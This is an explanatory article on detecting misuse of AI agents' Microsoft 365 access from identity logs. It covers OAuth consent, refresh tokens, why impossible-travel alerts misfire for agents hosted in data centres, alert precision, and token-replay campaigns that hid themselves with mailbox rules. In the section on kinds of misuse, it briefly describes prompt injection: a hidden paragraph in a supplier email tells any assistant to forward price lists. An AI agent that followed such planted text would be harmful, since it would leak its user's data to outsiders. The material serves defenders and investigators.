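# Detecting AI agent misuse from identity signals: unusual sign-ins, impossible travel and suspicious mailbox rules

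## How an AI agent gets access to an account, and what the logs record

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading mail or changing a file. To act for a person or company, it needs access to their accounts, and an outsider who gains control of that access can do whatever the agent can do. Security teams look for such misuse partly in identity signals, which are records of who signed in, from where and with which credential, which applications received which permissions, and what changed in the account afterwards. Some of these signals are older than AI agents, including sign-ins from unfamiliar countries, impossible travel and suspicious mailbox rules. Impossible travel means two sign-ins to one account from places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time. A mailbox rule is a stored instruction that moves,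 deletes, marks or forwards incoming mail, and intruders use such rules to hide warnings and replies from their victims.

These signals are based on assumptions about people, who are in one place at a time, mostly sleep at night and open messages one by one. An agent may run in a data centre on another continent and go through a thousand messages at three in the morning because its owner asked it to. Whether a log entry indicates misuse therefore depends a good deal on how the agent got access and whose name it acts under.

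An AI agent usually gets access to an account through OAuth, a standard that lets an application have limited access without being given the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, treats an agent that calls outside services like any other client application. It describes OAuth's consent screen as the main way consumers authorize agents to connect to their email or financial data.

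### From the consent screen to the mailbox

Suppose Ines, who buys parts for a manufacturer that uses Microsoft 365, wants an assistant called Deskhand to summarise her suppliers' emails every morning. Deskhand runs on its vendor's servers. She clicks a button on its website, which sends her browser to Microsoft Entra, the directory service that holds her firm's accounts. She types her password there and confirms the login on her phone, and Deskhand receives neither the password nor the confirmation. Entra records an interactive sign-in, the type of entry it keeps for logins where a person proved who they were. Microsoft describes a sign-in entry by who (the user), how (the client application) and what (the resource). In this entry, the user is Ines, the client application is Deskhand, and the resource is Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and calendars.

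Entra then checks whether anyone has approved the permissions Deskhand requests. Each named permission is called a scope. Deskhand requests Mail.Read, which lets it read a user's mail, and offline_access, which lets it keep working after Ines closes her browser. When a user or an administrator approves the requested scopes, the recorded approval is called consent.

Under the default policy in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, Ines cannot give this consent herself, because employees may not approve Mail.Read for an outside application. A separate policy lets them approve certain other mail permissions, but only for a few popular mail programs such as Thunderbird and Apple Mail. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, Microsoft stopped letting employees approve four file permissions in mid-August 2025 and added the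 mail permissions in a second round, due to finish by late November. Organisations with their own consent policies keep them, so employees at some firms can still approve Mail.Read themselves.

At Ines's firm the request goes to an administrator, Tomas, who approves Deskhand for everyone. Entra's audit log, which records changes to the directory, then shows two new entries. "Add service principal" records the creation of a service principal, which represents an application inside one organisation's directory. "Consent to application" records the consent itself. In *ChatGPT in your inbox?*, Graeber lists the fields of both entries: the time, the approving account and its IP address, the application's identifier, the organisation that owns the application, the scopes, whether an administrator gave the consent, and whether it covers one user or all of them. A shared correlation number links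 the two entries.

Because the approval covers the whole firm, the field for an individual user stays empty, and the record names Tomas, not Ines. When a colleague connects Deskhand a week later, Entra shows no prompt because the consent is already in place. The logs record that colleague's sign-ins but no new consent.

Ines signs in again, and this time Entra sends her browser back to Deskhand with a one-time code. Deskhand's server exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived credential for using the service, and a refresh token, a longer-lived one for getting new access tokens. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* gives the default life of an access token as one hour and rules out longer ones, because the ministry could not cut off a thief with an eight-hour token until it expired.

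The refresh token matters more for an agent. It lasts 90 days by default, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely in the browser. Each use brings a new token, so Ines may never have to sign in again if the assistant is in daily use. Microsoft does not revoke the old token when it issues the new one. Deskhand is an OAuth confidential client, meaning an application on a server that can keep its own secret, and its refresh token still works after Ines changes or resets her password. The token stops working if Ines or an administrator revokes her tokens. It also stops working if an administrator resets her password in the Entra admin centre, but not if the administrator does so in the Azure portal.

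Each of these exchanges leaves a non-interactive sign-in, which is a sign-in made by software using an existing credential, with no person at the screen. A client might fetch a new access token every hour, but Entra groups entries with the same application, user, IP address, status and resource into a single row with a count, so a full day of Deskhand's work can appear as one row. Microsoft notes that for confidential clients, the log shows the IP address from when the token was originally issued, not the address the refresh request came from. The row would therefore look the same if Deskhand's vendor moved its servers from Dublin to Singapore, or if a thief with both the refresh token and Deskhand's own secret made the requests.

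At six in the morning, Deskhand uses its access token to request new messages from Microsoft Graph. Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, records a mailbox audit event called MailItemsAccessed. Microsoft turns this event on by default for users with an E3 or E5 business licence. The event lists the ID of each message and shows that a client obtained it, whether or not anybody read it. Exchange combines all accesses within two minutes into one record and drops repeat accesses to the same message within an hour, unless a property such as the IP address or session differs.

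Red Canary, a security company, published a sample event from an application that read mail through Graph. The user field held the mailbox owner's name, a separate field held the application's identifier, and the IP address belonged to Microsoft. Red Canary found a Microsoft address every time the application's identifier was present, wherever the application was running. Some mail programs use an older interface, Exchange Web Services, and in attacks Red Canary investigated, the application's identifier could be missing from its usual field.

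The Microsoft Graph activity log would show the IP address of Deskhand's own server. It lists every request with the application, the user, the scopes, the caller's IP address and the exact item requested. An administrator has to switch the log on, and it needs a paid Entra licence and an Azure subscription to store the data. Microsoft estimates that a firm of 1,000 users would generate about 15 gibibytes a month.

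An investigator can link these records using two identifiers. Entra creates a session identifier at the interactive sign-in, and every token derived from that sign-in carries it. Each access token also has its own unique identifier. Both identifiers also appear in the Graph and mailbox logs, so an investigator can start from Ines's sign-in and find the messages Deskhand later opened in that session. Microsoft warns that some aggregated mailbox entries lack these identifiers, and Red Canary found the session identifier missing almost half the time in its own data.

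### Whose name appears in the log

Deskhand has delegated access, which is permission to act on a user's behalf within limits that the user or an administrator approved. Its log entries include both Ines's name and Deskhand's. Microsoft requires both the user and the application to be authorised, so the application can never reach anything the user could not. For example, an application with the delegated permission Files.Read.All can read only the files that its user can open, despite the permission's name.

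The two names don't show who decided on a given action. Ines may have typed a request, or Deskhand may have run on a schedule. Some newer tokens include a field that names the acting agent. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls this form of access a poor choice for automation that must run with no user signed in. A hosted assistant that works overnight on a refresh token is close to that case.

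Ines could have skipped the consent screen by running an agent inside her own browser, where she is already logged in to her mail. The agent then works in her session, so it needs no service principal, consent or token of its own, and the logs show Ines using Outlook on the web. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) states that no later log can separate what an agent did with a person's credential from what the person did. An analyst might guess from the pace of the clicks that software was involved, but the identity fields would not help confirm it. South adds that agents operating the screen directly also bypass the controls OAuth places on programs, because no scope limits them, so they can do everything the logged-in user can.

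An agent can also sign in as itself. In the older form, an application presents its own secret or certificate, with no user involved, and Entra logs the event as a service principal sign-in. The application uses application-only permissions, which only an administrator can approve and which give much broader access than delegated ones. An application with the application-only version of Files.Read.All can read any file in the organisation. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes such access as "fully unconstrained" within what the permission covers.

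Red Canary points out that Mail.Read exists as both a delegated and an application-only permission. The delegated version gives access to one user's mail, while the application-only version gives access to every user's. Someone who finds "Mail.Read" in a log still has to check which version it was.

Microsoft now also offers agent identities, which are directory accounts for AI agents, separate from their users' accounts. Their credentials are stored on a shared template called a blueprint, so stealing them may affect every agent that uses the blueprint (Compass Security, 2026). The sign-in log now has an Agent field that shows the type of agent and, for some types, the parent application.

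A separate identity makes an agent's actions easier to attribute, but the agent's name may not appear in every field where an investigator would look for it. In Red Canary's sample event, the application used application-only permissions, with no user present, but the user field still contained the mailbox owner's name.

### Four kinds of misuse

In session theft, an attacker takes the token that Ines's browser received when she logged in and uses it from another machine. She has already passed the password and phone checks, so the attacker doesn't have to. The attacker can then do anything in her mailbox that she can, including creating rules. The logs attribute this activity to Ines and don't mention Deskhand.

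A thief who breaks into Deskhand's servers can steal the tokens the vendor holds for all its customers. Each token allows only what its scopes allow, which for Ines means reading mail. The log entries name Ines and Deskhand, just as they do during normal use, and changing Ines's password doesn't stop the thief. If the stolen credential belongs to an application or agent with application-only permissions, the damage can extend to the whole organisation.

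An attacker can get access without stealing a credential by tricking someone into granting consent to an application. In the usual case, according to Microsoft, the attacker registers an application, often under a name close to a well-known product's, and sends people a link to a genuine Microsoft consent prompt. When someone clicks "Accept", the application receives a code, exchanges it for tokens, and can then call Microsoft's services on the victim's behalf. In 99% of the consent phishing attacks that Microsoft's incident response team has seen, the attackers asked for some combination of access to mail, contacts, mailbox settings, people, files and notes. The resulting consent record is accurate in every field, but it doesn't show what the victim believed they were approving.

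Finally, a legitimate agent can do harm with its own valid access, in which case the sign-in, token and application are all the right ones. One cause is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. A supplier's email to Ines might contain a hidden paragraph telling any assistant to forward her price lists. Deskhand could not forward anything from her mailbox with Mail.Read alone, but many assistants also have permission to send mail or change files. The other cause is error, as when an agent misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong folder.

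Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a model picks an agent's calls at run time, so there is no complete list of intended actions to check the log against. For an ordinary service, an engineer can make such a list by reading the code.

Real cases can combine these kinds of access. For example, an intruder using Ines's session could approve an application in her name if her firm's policy allows it, and the consent record would look as if she had approved it herself.

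### Baselines, false positives, precision and coverage

Many detectors compare new activity with a behavioural baseline, a stored description of what is normal for a particular user or application. Ines's baseline might hold her usual countries, devices and working hours, while Deskhand's might hold the items it requests, the number of messages it opens and the time of its morning run. WithSecure's *Basic Logging and Attack Detection in Microsoft Graph* notes that each application can have a different "normal", so one baseline will not work for all of them. A newly connected agent has no history from which to build a baseline. An agent's habits can also change in an afternoon if its owner gives it a new job, so baselines for agents are likely to produce more false alarms than baselines for, say, a backup program.

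Alerts about heavy mailbox reading can be false positives, meaning that the activity was legitimate. Elastic's *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed* lists data migrations, approved scripts and helpdesk staff who handle a lot of email as everyday causes. A legitimate mail-reading assistant could easily be another.

Precision, the share of alerts that are about real misuse, depends as much on how rare misuse is as on how good the detector is. Suppose Ines's firm has 20,000 sign-ins a day, two of them by an attacker, and a detector flags both of those along with one in every thousand legitimate sign-ins. It would raise about 20 false alerts and two true ones, so its precision would be roughly 9%.

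Coverage is the share of misuse that a detector can detect, and it can be low even when precision is perfect. If half of the misuse at a firm runs through stolen application tokens, a detector that reads only interactive sign-ins can cover at most the other half. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a count of the misuse that went undetected. A firm can stage attacks on itself to find out which ones leave a trace, and it can check which logs it has. Some gaps come from the provider. For example, Microsoft leaves sign-ins by its own applications out of the service principal log when those applications act without a user. Other gaps exist because the firm lacks the necessary licence or hasn't switched on a setting.

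## Impossible-travel alerts when the assistant runs in a data centre

An impossible-travel alert starts from two log entries for one account, each with a time and an IP address. The detector looks up both addresses in a database that assigns blocks of addresses to places, then divides the distance between the two places by the time between the entries. If the resulting speed is over a set limit, usually about the speed of an airliner, the detector checks for two harmless explanations. The traffic may have come through a VPN, a service that sends it out through a server somewhere else, or from a place where the user or many colleagues regularly sign in. If neither applies, the detector raises an alert.

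Suppose Ines signs in from London at 09:00, and at 09:05 Deskhand signs in to her account from its server, which the vendor now runs in Virginia. The two places are about 5,900 km apart, so travelling between them in five minutes would require a speed of roughly 71,000 km/h. An airliner needs more than seven hours for the trip. The resulting impossible-travel alert is a false positive, because Ines was in London and her software was in Virginia the whole time.

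Elastic, a security software company, publishes the code for its May 2026 detection rule *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, which shows one version of the calculation in full. Every 30 minutes, the rule takes the successful interactive sign-ins from the last 90 minutes, groups each user's sign-ins by country and region, and averages the coordinates in each group into a single point. It then draws a box around the user's points and measures the diagonal. This equals the distance between the points when there are two regions, but with more regions it can be longer than the distance between any two of them. The rule raises an alert if the diagonal is at least 500 km, the implied speed is at least 800 km/h, and the user appeared in no more than five regions.

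The 500 km minimum prevents small location errors from triggering alerts. Without it, two sign-ins a minute apart that a database places 20 km from each other would imply a speed of 1,200 km/h. The minimum also means that a server in Dublin, about 460 km from London, would never trigger the rule. One in Frankfurt, about 640 km away, would do so only if its sign-in came within 48 minutes of Ines's. Two sign-ins less than a minute apart raise no alert, because the code computes no speed when the number of minutes is zero.

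To help the analyst, Elastic also measures the direct distance between the user's first and last sign-ins in the window. If that distance is small and the diagonal is large, the account appeared somewhere far away between those sign-ins, which Elastic describes as typical of attackers replaying a phished login. An assistant that signs in from Virginia between two of Ines's own logins would produce the same pattern.

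### What Microsoft, Okta and Google document

Microsoft has two travel detections: impossible travel in Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors activity in cloud applications, and atypical travel in Entra ID Protection, which rates sign-ins and users for risk. Entra's unfamiliar sign-in properties detection flags anything new about a sign-in, regardless of travel speed. Okta, which sells login services, calls its travel check velocity.

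| Detection | What sets it off | Learning period | When it runs | Non-interactive sign-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel (Defender) | Activity in two distant countries in less than the travel time | 7 days | Afterwards | No alerts |
| Atypical travel (Entra) | Two distant sign-ins, at least one of which may be unusual for the user | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first | Afterwards | Not stated |
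| Unfamiliar sign-in properties (Entra) | An address, network, location, device or browser that is new for the user | At least 5 days | During the sign-in | Included |
| Velocity (Okta) | More than 805 km/h between two successive successful sign-ins | None in days; needs an earlier sign-in | During the sign-in | No address check on token refreshes |

According to Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies*, the impossible-travel detection compares countries and raises no alert for two actions in the same country or in bordering ones. An employee in Chicago could therefore use an assistant running in Virginia all day without an alert, but so could a thief using the employee's account from Virginia. The exemption does not cover an employee in London who uses the same assistant.

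An administrator can adjust the detection with a sensitivity slider. The low setting suppresses alerts for activity that is common for the user or the organisation. The medium setting suppresses them only for activity that is common for the user, and the high setting leaves only a built-in list of suppressions. At low and medium, Microsoft also excludes trips where both addresses are marked as safe. If Tomas marked Deskhand's server as a corporate address, Ines would cause no alert from the office, whose address is also marked as corporate, but she could cause one from a hotel.

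These settings may not last. Microsoft told administrators in the notice *MC1169078* (2025) that it would eventually move all the built-in activity policies in Defender for Cloud Apps to a model in which its own researchers add, remove and change detections.

The timing in the table matters more for software than for people. Microsoft says the details of a real-time detection take five to ten minutes to appear in reports, while those of a detection calculated afterwards can take up to 48 hours. In that time, an assistant, or a thief with its access, could read an entire mailbox many times over. A real-time detection can trigger a policy that requires a second login step before granting access. That works well when Ines is at her desk, but when Deskhand makes the request at six in the morning, nobody is there to respond to the prompt and the job would fail.

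Microsoft turns off its "unfamiliar sign-in properties" detection for a new user until it has enough history, and may do so again after a long inactive period. It advises extra scrutiny when the detection fires on a non-interactive sign-in, because someone may be replaying a stolen token. Microsoft's separate anomalous token alert looks for token replay more directly.

Okta compares each sign-in with a set number of earlier sign-ins rather than days. By default, according to Okta's *About behavior types*, a country is new if it doesn't appear in the user's last 10 successful sign-ins, a city if it isn't in the last 20, and an IP address if it isn't in the last 50. When the history is too short to decide, the result is "unknown", and Okta asks for a second login step if the policy includes one (*Behavior detection System Log events*). An administrator's policy can also demand further proof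 immediately after the velocity check detects implausibly fast travel, such as a sign-in from New York followed an hour later by one from Los Angeles (*Add a velocity behavior*).

Google's thresholds are harder to determine. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, note that few online services publish how their login checks work, so they tested Google, Amazon and Facebook using their own accounts. Google's behaviour depended on how they had created the account, and several of their test cases rarely triggered any extra check. The results cover consumer logins in 2023 and don't include a speed limit or learning period to compare with Microsoft's and Okta's.

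### False alarms from networks, maps and hosted software

A VPN causes false alarms when the detector isn't configured to recognise it. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* recommends adding the VPN's address range to Defender and tagging it. The same guide describes a more awkward case, in which an employee's phone still appears to be connected through the company network during a flight and then connects from the destination on landing, so the log shows the wrong departure time for a real journey.

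Mobile networks have a similar effect even when nobody travels. Elastic explains that carriers often route traffic through regional hubs, so a phone can seem to be in the hub's region or even in another country. An administrator on the *Microsoft Defender for Identity* forum describes alerts for employees abroad whose phones switch between local Wi-Fi and the mobile network. The administrator had built a custom rule on Microsoft's impossible-travel records and couldn't find a way to filter out non-interactive sign-ins. Microsoft's own alerts exclude those sign-ins, so a firm that writes its own rule may get unwanted alerts that Microsoft's version wouldn't raise.

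Sometimes the location data are wrong. In *Wrong GeoLocation assigned to IPs*, Jones (2026) asked Microsoft how to correct the location of an IP address that Microsoft's service placed in Denmark. The affected organisation allows sign-ins only from inside the United States. Providers depend on databases that lag behind changes in who uses which addresses. Okta's *About Behavior Detection* states that Okta gets its location data from a third party and updates them weekly.

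Cloud services can also cause false alerts, because the address in a log may belong to a provider's machine. Mora (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Impossible Travel Activity*, reported a series of alerts in January 2026 between ordinary American addresses and three Mexican addresses that belonged to Microsoft's OneDrive service. The alerts appeared when someone viewed a file in SharePoint and then opened or uploaded the same file through OneDrive. An administrator in Britain replied that the same was happening there with addresses in the Netherlands. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Mexican alerts should not have occurred, because the United States and Mexico share a border and the detection is supposed to suppress cloud addresses that don't indicate a physical location. These are only two administrators' accounts, but they suggest that the suppression is less reliable than the documentation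 implies. An assistant that handles files through Microsoft's services could plausibly trigger the same alerts.

Anthropic has documented a related failure in the connector that lets its assistant, Claude, use a customer's Microsoft 365 mail and files. In Anthropic's tests, Entra evaluated each employee's first sign-in normally but treated every later request as coming from Anthropic's IP addresses, wherever the employee was. A firm that allows access only from its own network therefore blocks the connector for everyone. The later requests also include a record of the device the employee used to connect, so a single request can pair the employee's laptop with a data centre's network.

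Anthropic recommends that the firm exempt Anthropic's address ranges from the location policy. For one deployment of its desktop app, it also offers a local connector that calls Microsoft from the employee's computer, so the assistant and its user appear in the same place.

An exemption works only if the vendor's list of addresses is complete. In the forum thread *Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json but seeing calls from other IPs*, a developer had allowed the addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's connectors, then received calls from Microsoft Azure addresses that weren't on the list. A reply described this as expected in ChatGPT's developer mode. Azure rents servers to the public, so exempting all Azure addresses would also exempt sign-ins from its other customers' servers.

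The London and Virginia calculation applies most directly to an agent that works in a browser on its vendor's servers, because the login takes place in the data centre and Entra records an interactive sign-in from Virginia. Elastic lists the human equivalent, employees who sign in from cloud-hosted desktops, among its known false positives.

### Which address the log records when a token is refreshed

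Deskhand refreshes its token instead of logging in that way. Because it is a confidential client, Microsoft's log keeps showing the IP address from which the token was first issued. Nylas, which runs servers that synchronise customers' mailboxes, confirms this in *Connections from user IPs shown in the Azure sign-in (non-interactive) logs*. It tells administrators to expect many entries a day under the address of the person who signed in, although the traffic comes from Nylas. Nylas says Microsoft does this so that administrators can trace a token back to whoever approved it. Microsoft was already doing this when Moore (2022) asked on its forum why the log showed the user's address instead of the web service's.

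With that address in the log, the calculated travel speed is zero. Ines signs in from London at 09:00, and when Deskhand refreshes its token from Virginia at 09:05, the log shows London again. The travel test therefore raises no false alarm about the assistant. It would also miss a thief in Singapore who had stolen both the refresh token and Deskhand's secret, because the thief's entry would show London too.

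The old address can also produce an apparent journey that never happened. Suppose Ines connects Deskhand in London on Monday and flies to New York on Wednesday. On Thursday she signs in there, and five minutes later Deskhand refreshes its token, which the log records under Monday's London address. A detector that read both types of entry would calculate a speed of about 67,000 km/h, wherever Deskhand's server was.

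Elastic excludes non-interactive sign-ins for the opposite reason. It says token refreshes routinely leave through cloud regions unrelated to the user, which implies that some of these entries do show a data centre's address. Microsoft's rule covers only confidential clients, so entries from other types of client may well show the true source. A firm therefore needs to know which type of client produced an entry to interpret its address.

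Anthropic's tests add a complication. If Entra evaluates the connector's later requests as coming from Anthropic's addresses, it evidently has those addresses when it applies a policy. This may not contradict the log rule, which covers what Entra records rather than what it checks. The connector also gets its tokens through another exchange, in which Anthropic's server trades one token for another on the user's behalf, and Entra may handle that step differently from an ordinary refresh. To check this, a firm would have to run its own assistant from a known address and compare the policy result with the log entry.

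Okta has the same gap for a different reason. It checks IP addresses only at the initial authentication and trusts later refresh requests because the user has already established a session. Its log can therefore show a refresh from an address that the firm's policy forbids, and Okta treats this as expected behaviour.

The assistant's real IP address appears in other logs. Nylas directs administrators to the logs of the services it connects to. For Deskhand, that is the Microsoft Graph activity log. For directory changes, Microsoft says the audit log usually shows the address of the application that used the access token.

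With those logs, it is better to compare Deskhand's address with its own past addresses than to run the travel test, which Ines in London and Deskhand in Virginia would fail every morning. Defender has a similar detection, which Microsoft now calls "OAuth application activity from an unknown ISP". It alerts when an application connects through an internet provider that is uncommon for it. This could catch the thief in Singapore, but not one who uses the tokens from inside the vendor's own servers.

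### Error rates measured on a live service

Providers don't publish error rates for their travel alerts. The best measurements come from research on risk-based authentication, in which a service scores each login and asks for extra proof when the score is high. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied a login service of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. Their data covered 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users between February 2020 and February 2021. Of the 12.5 million attempts that succeeded, the company's security team had identified 87 as account takeovers.

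The researchers used a scoring model that, by their account, Google, Amazon and LinkedIn had used in some form. It compares how common each feature of a login is across the whole service with how common it is for the user:

S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | u)] × … × [p(u | attack) / p(u | legit)]

Each x is one feature of the login, such as its country or browser. Each fraction except the last divides that value's share of all logins by its share of the user's own logins. The last fraction compares the chance that an attack targets this user with the user's share of all legitimate logins. If 2% of all logins come from the United States but only 0.1% of Ines's do, an American address multiplies her score by 20. If 90% of all logins and almost all of hers come from Britain, a British address multiplies it by about 0.9. The model in the study also gives each feature a weight, and the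 exact IP address counts for more than the country.

Wiefling and colleagues replayed the legitimate logins in order and tested the model against simulated attackers who already had the password. The naive attacker used IP addresses from anywhere in the world. The VPN attacker used an IP address in the victim's country and a popular browser, and the targeted attacker also imitated the victim's likely location and device. The researchers then set the threshold to block a given share of each type of attacker and counted how often it inconvenienced real users. The median results for a user with 12 past logins were as follows.

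| Share of attackers blocked | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Every 4th login | Every 3rd | Every 2.4 |
| 99% | Every 6th login | Every 4th | Every 4th |
| 98% | Every 12th login | Every 6th | Every 6th |

The 87 real takeovers were much harder to separate from normal use. The model could catch 78% of them if the median user had to give extra proof at every sixth login. Catching 90% required extra proof at every login. The 87 include only takeovers that the security team noticed, so the true detection rate might be lower.

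Location was a strong signal. About 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country, roughly 2.2 million compared with 58,000 from inside it. This is good evidence that a country check stops crude attacks on passwords. But an attacker can get past the check by renting a server in the victim's country, which the researchers treated as an ordinary capability.

People who logged in less often had to give extra proof more often. With the threshold set to block 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, the model required extra proof from daily users at about every fourth login and from weekly or less frequent users at almost every login. An earlier and much smaller study, *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), also found that the model rarely required extra proof in most configurations. Wiefling and colleagues report that the earlier study had 780 users and that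 both studies showed broadly the same pattern.

These figures come from Norwegian customers typing passwords into a consumer service before AI agents had access to people's accounts, and the study didn't test stolen tokens. Still, a well-designed detector with a year of real data flagged about one legitimate login in six to catch most real takeovers. For customers, this means typing in an extra code now and then, but a security analyst couldn't keep up if each of those flags went to them.

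### Rare attacks and many alerts

The reason is the base rate, the share of all sign-ins that are malicious. Suppose again that Ines's firm has 20,000 sign-ins a day, two of them by an attacker. Its travel detector catches 90% of malicious sign-ins and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, which sounds respectable. On an average day it catches 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 attacks and raises 19,998 × 0.01, or about 200, false alerts. Its precision is

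1.8 / (1.8 + 200) ≈ 0.9%

so fewer than one alert in a hundred is about a real attack. Better detection would hardly help. A detector that caught both attackers every time would still have a precision of about 1%. Fewer false alarms would help far more, which is why providers put so much effort into suppression. At one false alarm in every six logins, as in the Telenor study, the firm would have more than 3,000 false alerts a day.

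Suppose 500 employees start using an agent that logs in every morning through a browser in a Virginia data centre, and the detector flags all of these logins. It then produces about 700 false alerts a day and still 1.8 true ones, so precision drops to about 0.26%. The firm could suppress alerts from that data centre to bring false alerts back to about 200 a day. But if one of the two attackers rents a server there, the detector will catch only 0.9 attacks a day on average, half as many as before.

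For this reason, Elastic warns against exempting all cloud networks and recommends exempting only the specific network a firm uses. It also advises analysts to treat an interactive sign-in from a hosting provider as highly suspicious, because ordinary users don't normally connect through one. That advice becomes less reliable as more employees adopt cloud-hosted agents.

A model that learns from past logins can misjudge new ones even if nobody adds an exemption. If half the logins in Ines's history come from her agent in Virginia, an American address multiplies her score by 0.04 (2% divided by 50%) instead of 20, and a British address multiplies it by 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). On this feature alone, a thief in Virginia would look safer than Ines in London. Agents with their own identities can have separate baselines, which avoids mixing the two histories but has other problems.

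Assistants like Deskhand, which work from refresh tokens, distort the rates in another way. If they add 20,000 non-interactive sign-ins a day, all under their users' old addresses, and the detector flags none of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.5% because the same 200 false alerts are spread over 40,000 entries. If one of the two attackers then switches to a stolen refresh token, the detector's catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. A manager who followed only the false-alarm rate would think the detector had improved, even though analysts would have just as many false alerts to read and half as many true ones.

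## Stolen Microsoft 365 sessions and the mailbox rules that hid them

In 2026, two security companies described intruders who used stolen sessions to enter Microsoft 365 accounts and created mailbox rules so that the owners wouldn't notice. Huntress followed one campaign through 79 organisations over ten weeks, and Reco examined eight takeovers at a single organisation. The accounts in both cases belonged to people, and neither company reported stolen agent credentials. But many AI agents get access through accounts like these. A thief in Ines's mailbox would leave traces in the same logs as Deskhand, and an analyst would have to tell the two apart.

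### How the attackers got the sessions

Both cases involved adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which a fake login page relays the victim's entries to the real one. Suppose Ines clicks a link in an email about a shared invoice. The page looks like Microsoft's, but a server behind it passes her password to Microsoft. Microsoft asks for a code from her phone, the server shows her the same request, and she enters the code, which the server relays. Microsoft accepts the login and issues the session token to the server, because the login came from there. The attacker can then load the token into another browser and open her mailbox without entering another code.

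Entra records this as an interactive sign-in by Ines, with the right password and phone, but from the IP address of the attacker's server. When the attacker moves the token to another machine, a second address appears in the same session. An analyst can search for sessions that jump between unrelated addresses, but a laptop that moves from office Wi-Fi to a phone's hotspot produces the same pattern.

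Huntress also found tokens that the attacker had obtained through device-code phishing. Microsoft offers device-code login for equipment such as smart TVs and printers, which can't show an ordinary login page. The device displays a short code, which its owner enters on a Microsoft page using another computer. An attacker can start such a login, send Ines the code with a plausible story, and receive the tokens when she enters it. The page is genuine, so checking the web address wouldn't protect her.

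Attackers can use a phishing service instead of building the relay pages themselves. Elastic describes one, Tycoon 2FA, which supplies ready-made pages and steals session tokens from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. At its peak it accounted for roughly 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, and it reached more than 500,000 organisations a month. Microsoft and Europol led a takedown in March 2026 that seized over 300 domains, but the operators adapted within weeks.

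### Huntress's ten-week campaign

*Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Huntress counted 497 successful sign-ins and more than 200,000 failed ones between 14 July and 22 September 2026, so about one attempt in 400 worked. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number of compromised accounts at 97, or about five successful sign-ins per account. Huntress calls the method "token spraying", after password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

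The attacker used newly stolen sessions quickly. On 21 July, a session was used from the attacker's hosting company 12 minutes after the victim reached the phone prompt, and on 22 September the gap was four minutes. From 11 September, the attacker ran an automated program that reused captured tokens and completed hundreds of sign-ins in four days. Those four days accounted for a large part of the campaign's successful sign-ins.

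Most of the traffic came from one range of IP addresses at 1337 Services, a hosting provider incorporated in Hamburg. The attacker moved between six of these addresses in four phases, with breaks of a week or two between some phases. Huntress estimated that blocking any one address would have stopped one phase at most. Blocking the whole range would have worked better, but a firm would have had to know about it in advance. Entra ID Protection independently flagged several of the addresses.

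Stolen sessions expire, so the attacker also set up ways to return. Huntress found at least 48 fake computers in the victims' Entra directories, each named "DESKTOP-" followed by eight hexadecimal characters, much like the names Windows gives to new machines. A registered device can let an attacker request tokens for longer than the stolen session would, and it stays in the directory until someone deletes it. At 19 organisations, the attacker removed the victim's existing login methods and registered a new one within three hours of the first sign-in. In the July incident, an authenticator app labelled "iPhone 13" was active on the account less than 51 minutes after the hijacking. The attacker can use such an app to approve new logins even after the victim changes the password.

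The directory records all of these changes, wherever the attacker was. An employee who gets a new phone produces some of the same records, but rarely in the same hour as a sign-in from an unfamiliar hosting company.

### Reco's eight accounts and the token alerts

Reco's case was smaller but has more detailed timings. ThreatRoundup's *A Rule Named 'a'* (2026) summarises Reco's report of 18 November. An intruder took over three accounts at one organisation on 23 October and five more between 4 and 9 November. Reco thinks the intruder probably used relay phishing for at least three of the eight. For two others, the intruder carried out the whole takeover from one rented server. The phishing server used web addresses that imitated SharePoint, Google Drive and webmail pages. New addresses kept appearing after the organisation contained the intrusion, which suggests the phishing extended to other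 victims.

When the intruder replayed a stolen session from a second address, Entra raised an "anomalous token" alert within about two minutes. Microsoft says this detection looks for abnormal characteristics in a token, such as an unusual lifetime or use from an unfamiliar location, and can run during the sign-in or afterwards. Microsoft lists session tokens and refresh tokens as covered, but not access tokens. A thief can present a stolen access token directly to the mail service without contacting Entra until the token expires.

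Attackers created the mailbox rule a median of about seven minutes after the first sign-in. An analyst who opened the alert immediately would typically have had roughly five minutes to stop the rule. In the fastest takeover, the rule was in place after 48 seconds, probably before any alert. ThreatRoundup credits automated containment with limiting the damage and recommends that firms automatically disable an account and revoke its tokens when this kind of alert appears.

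The difficulty with that advice is false positives. Microsoft says it originally tuned the anomalous token detection to produce more noise than its other detections. It has since reduced the noise, but still warns of a higher than normal chance of false positives at low and medium risk levels. A firm that disables accounts only on high-risk alerts avoids most of that problem, but leaves open any stolen session that Microsoft has rated lower. A cloud-hosted assistant could add to the noise, because when first connected it also looks like an unfamiliar application using a token from an unfamiliar location.

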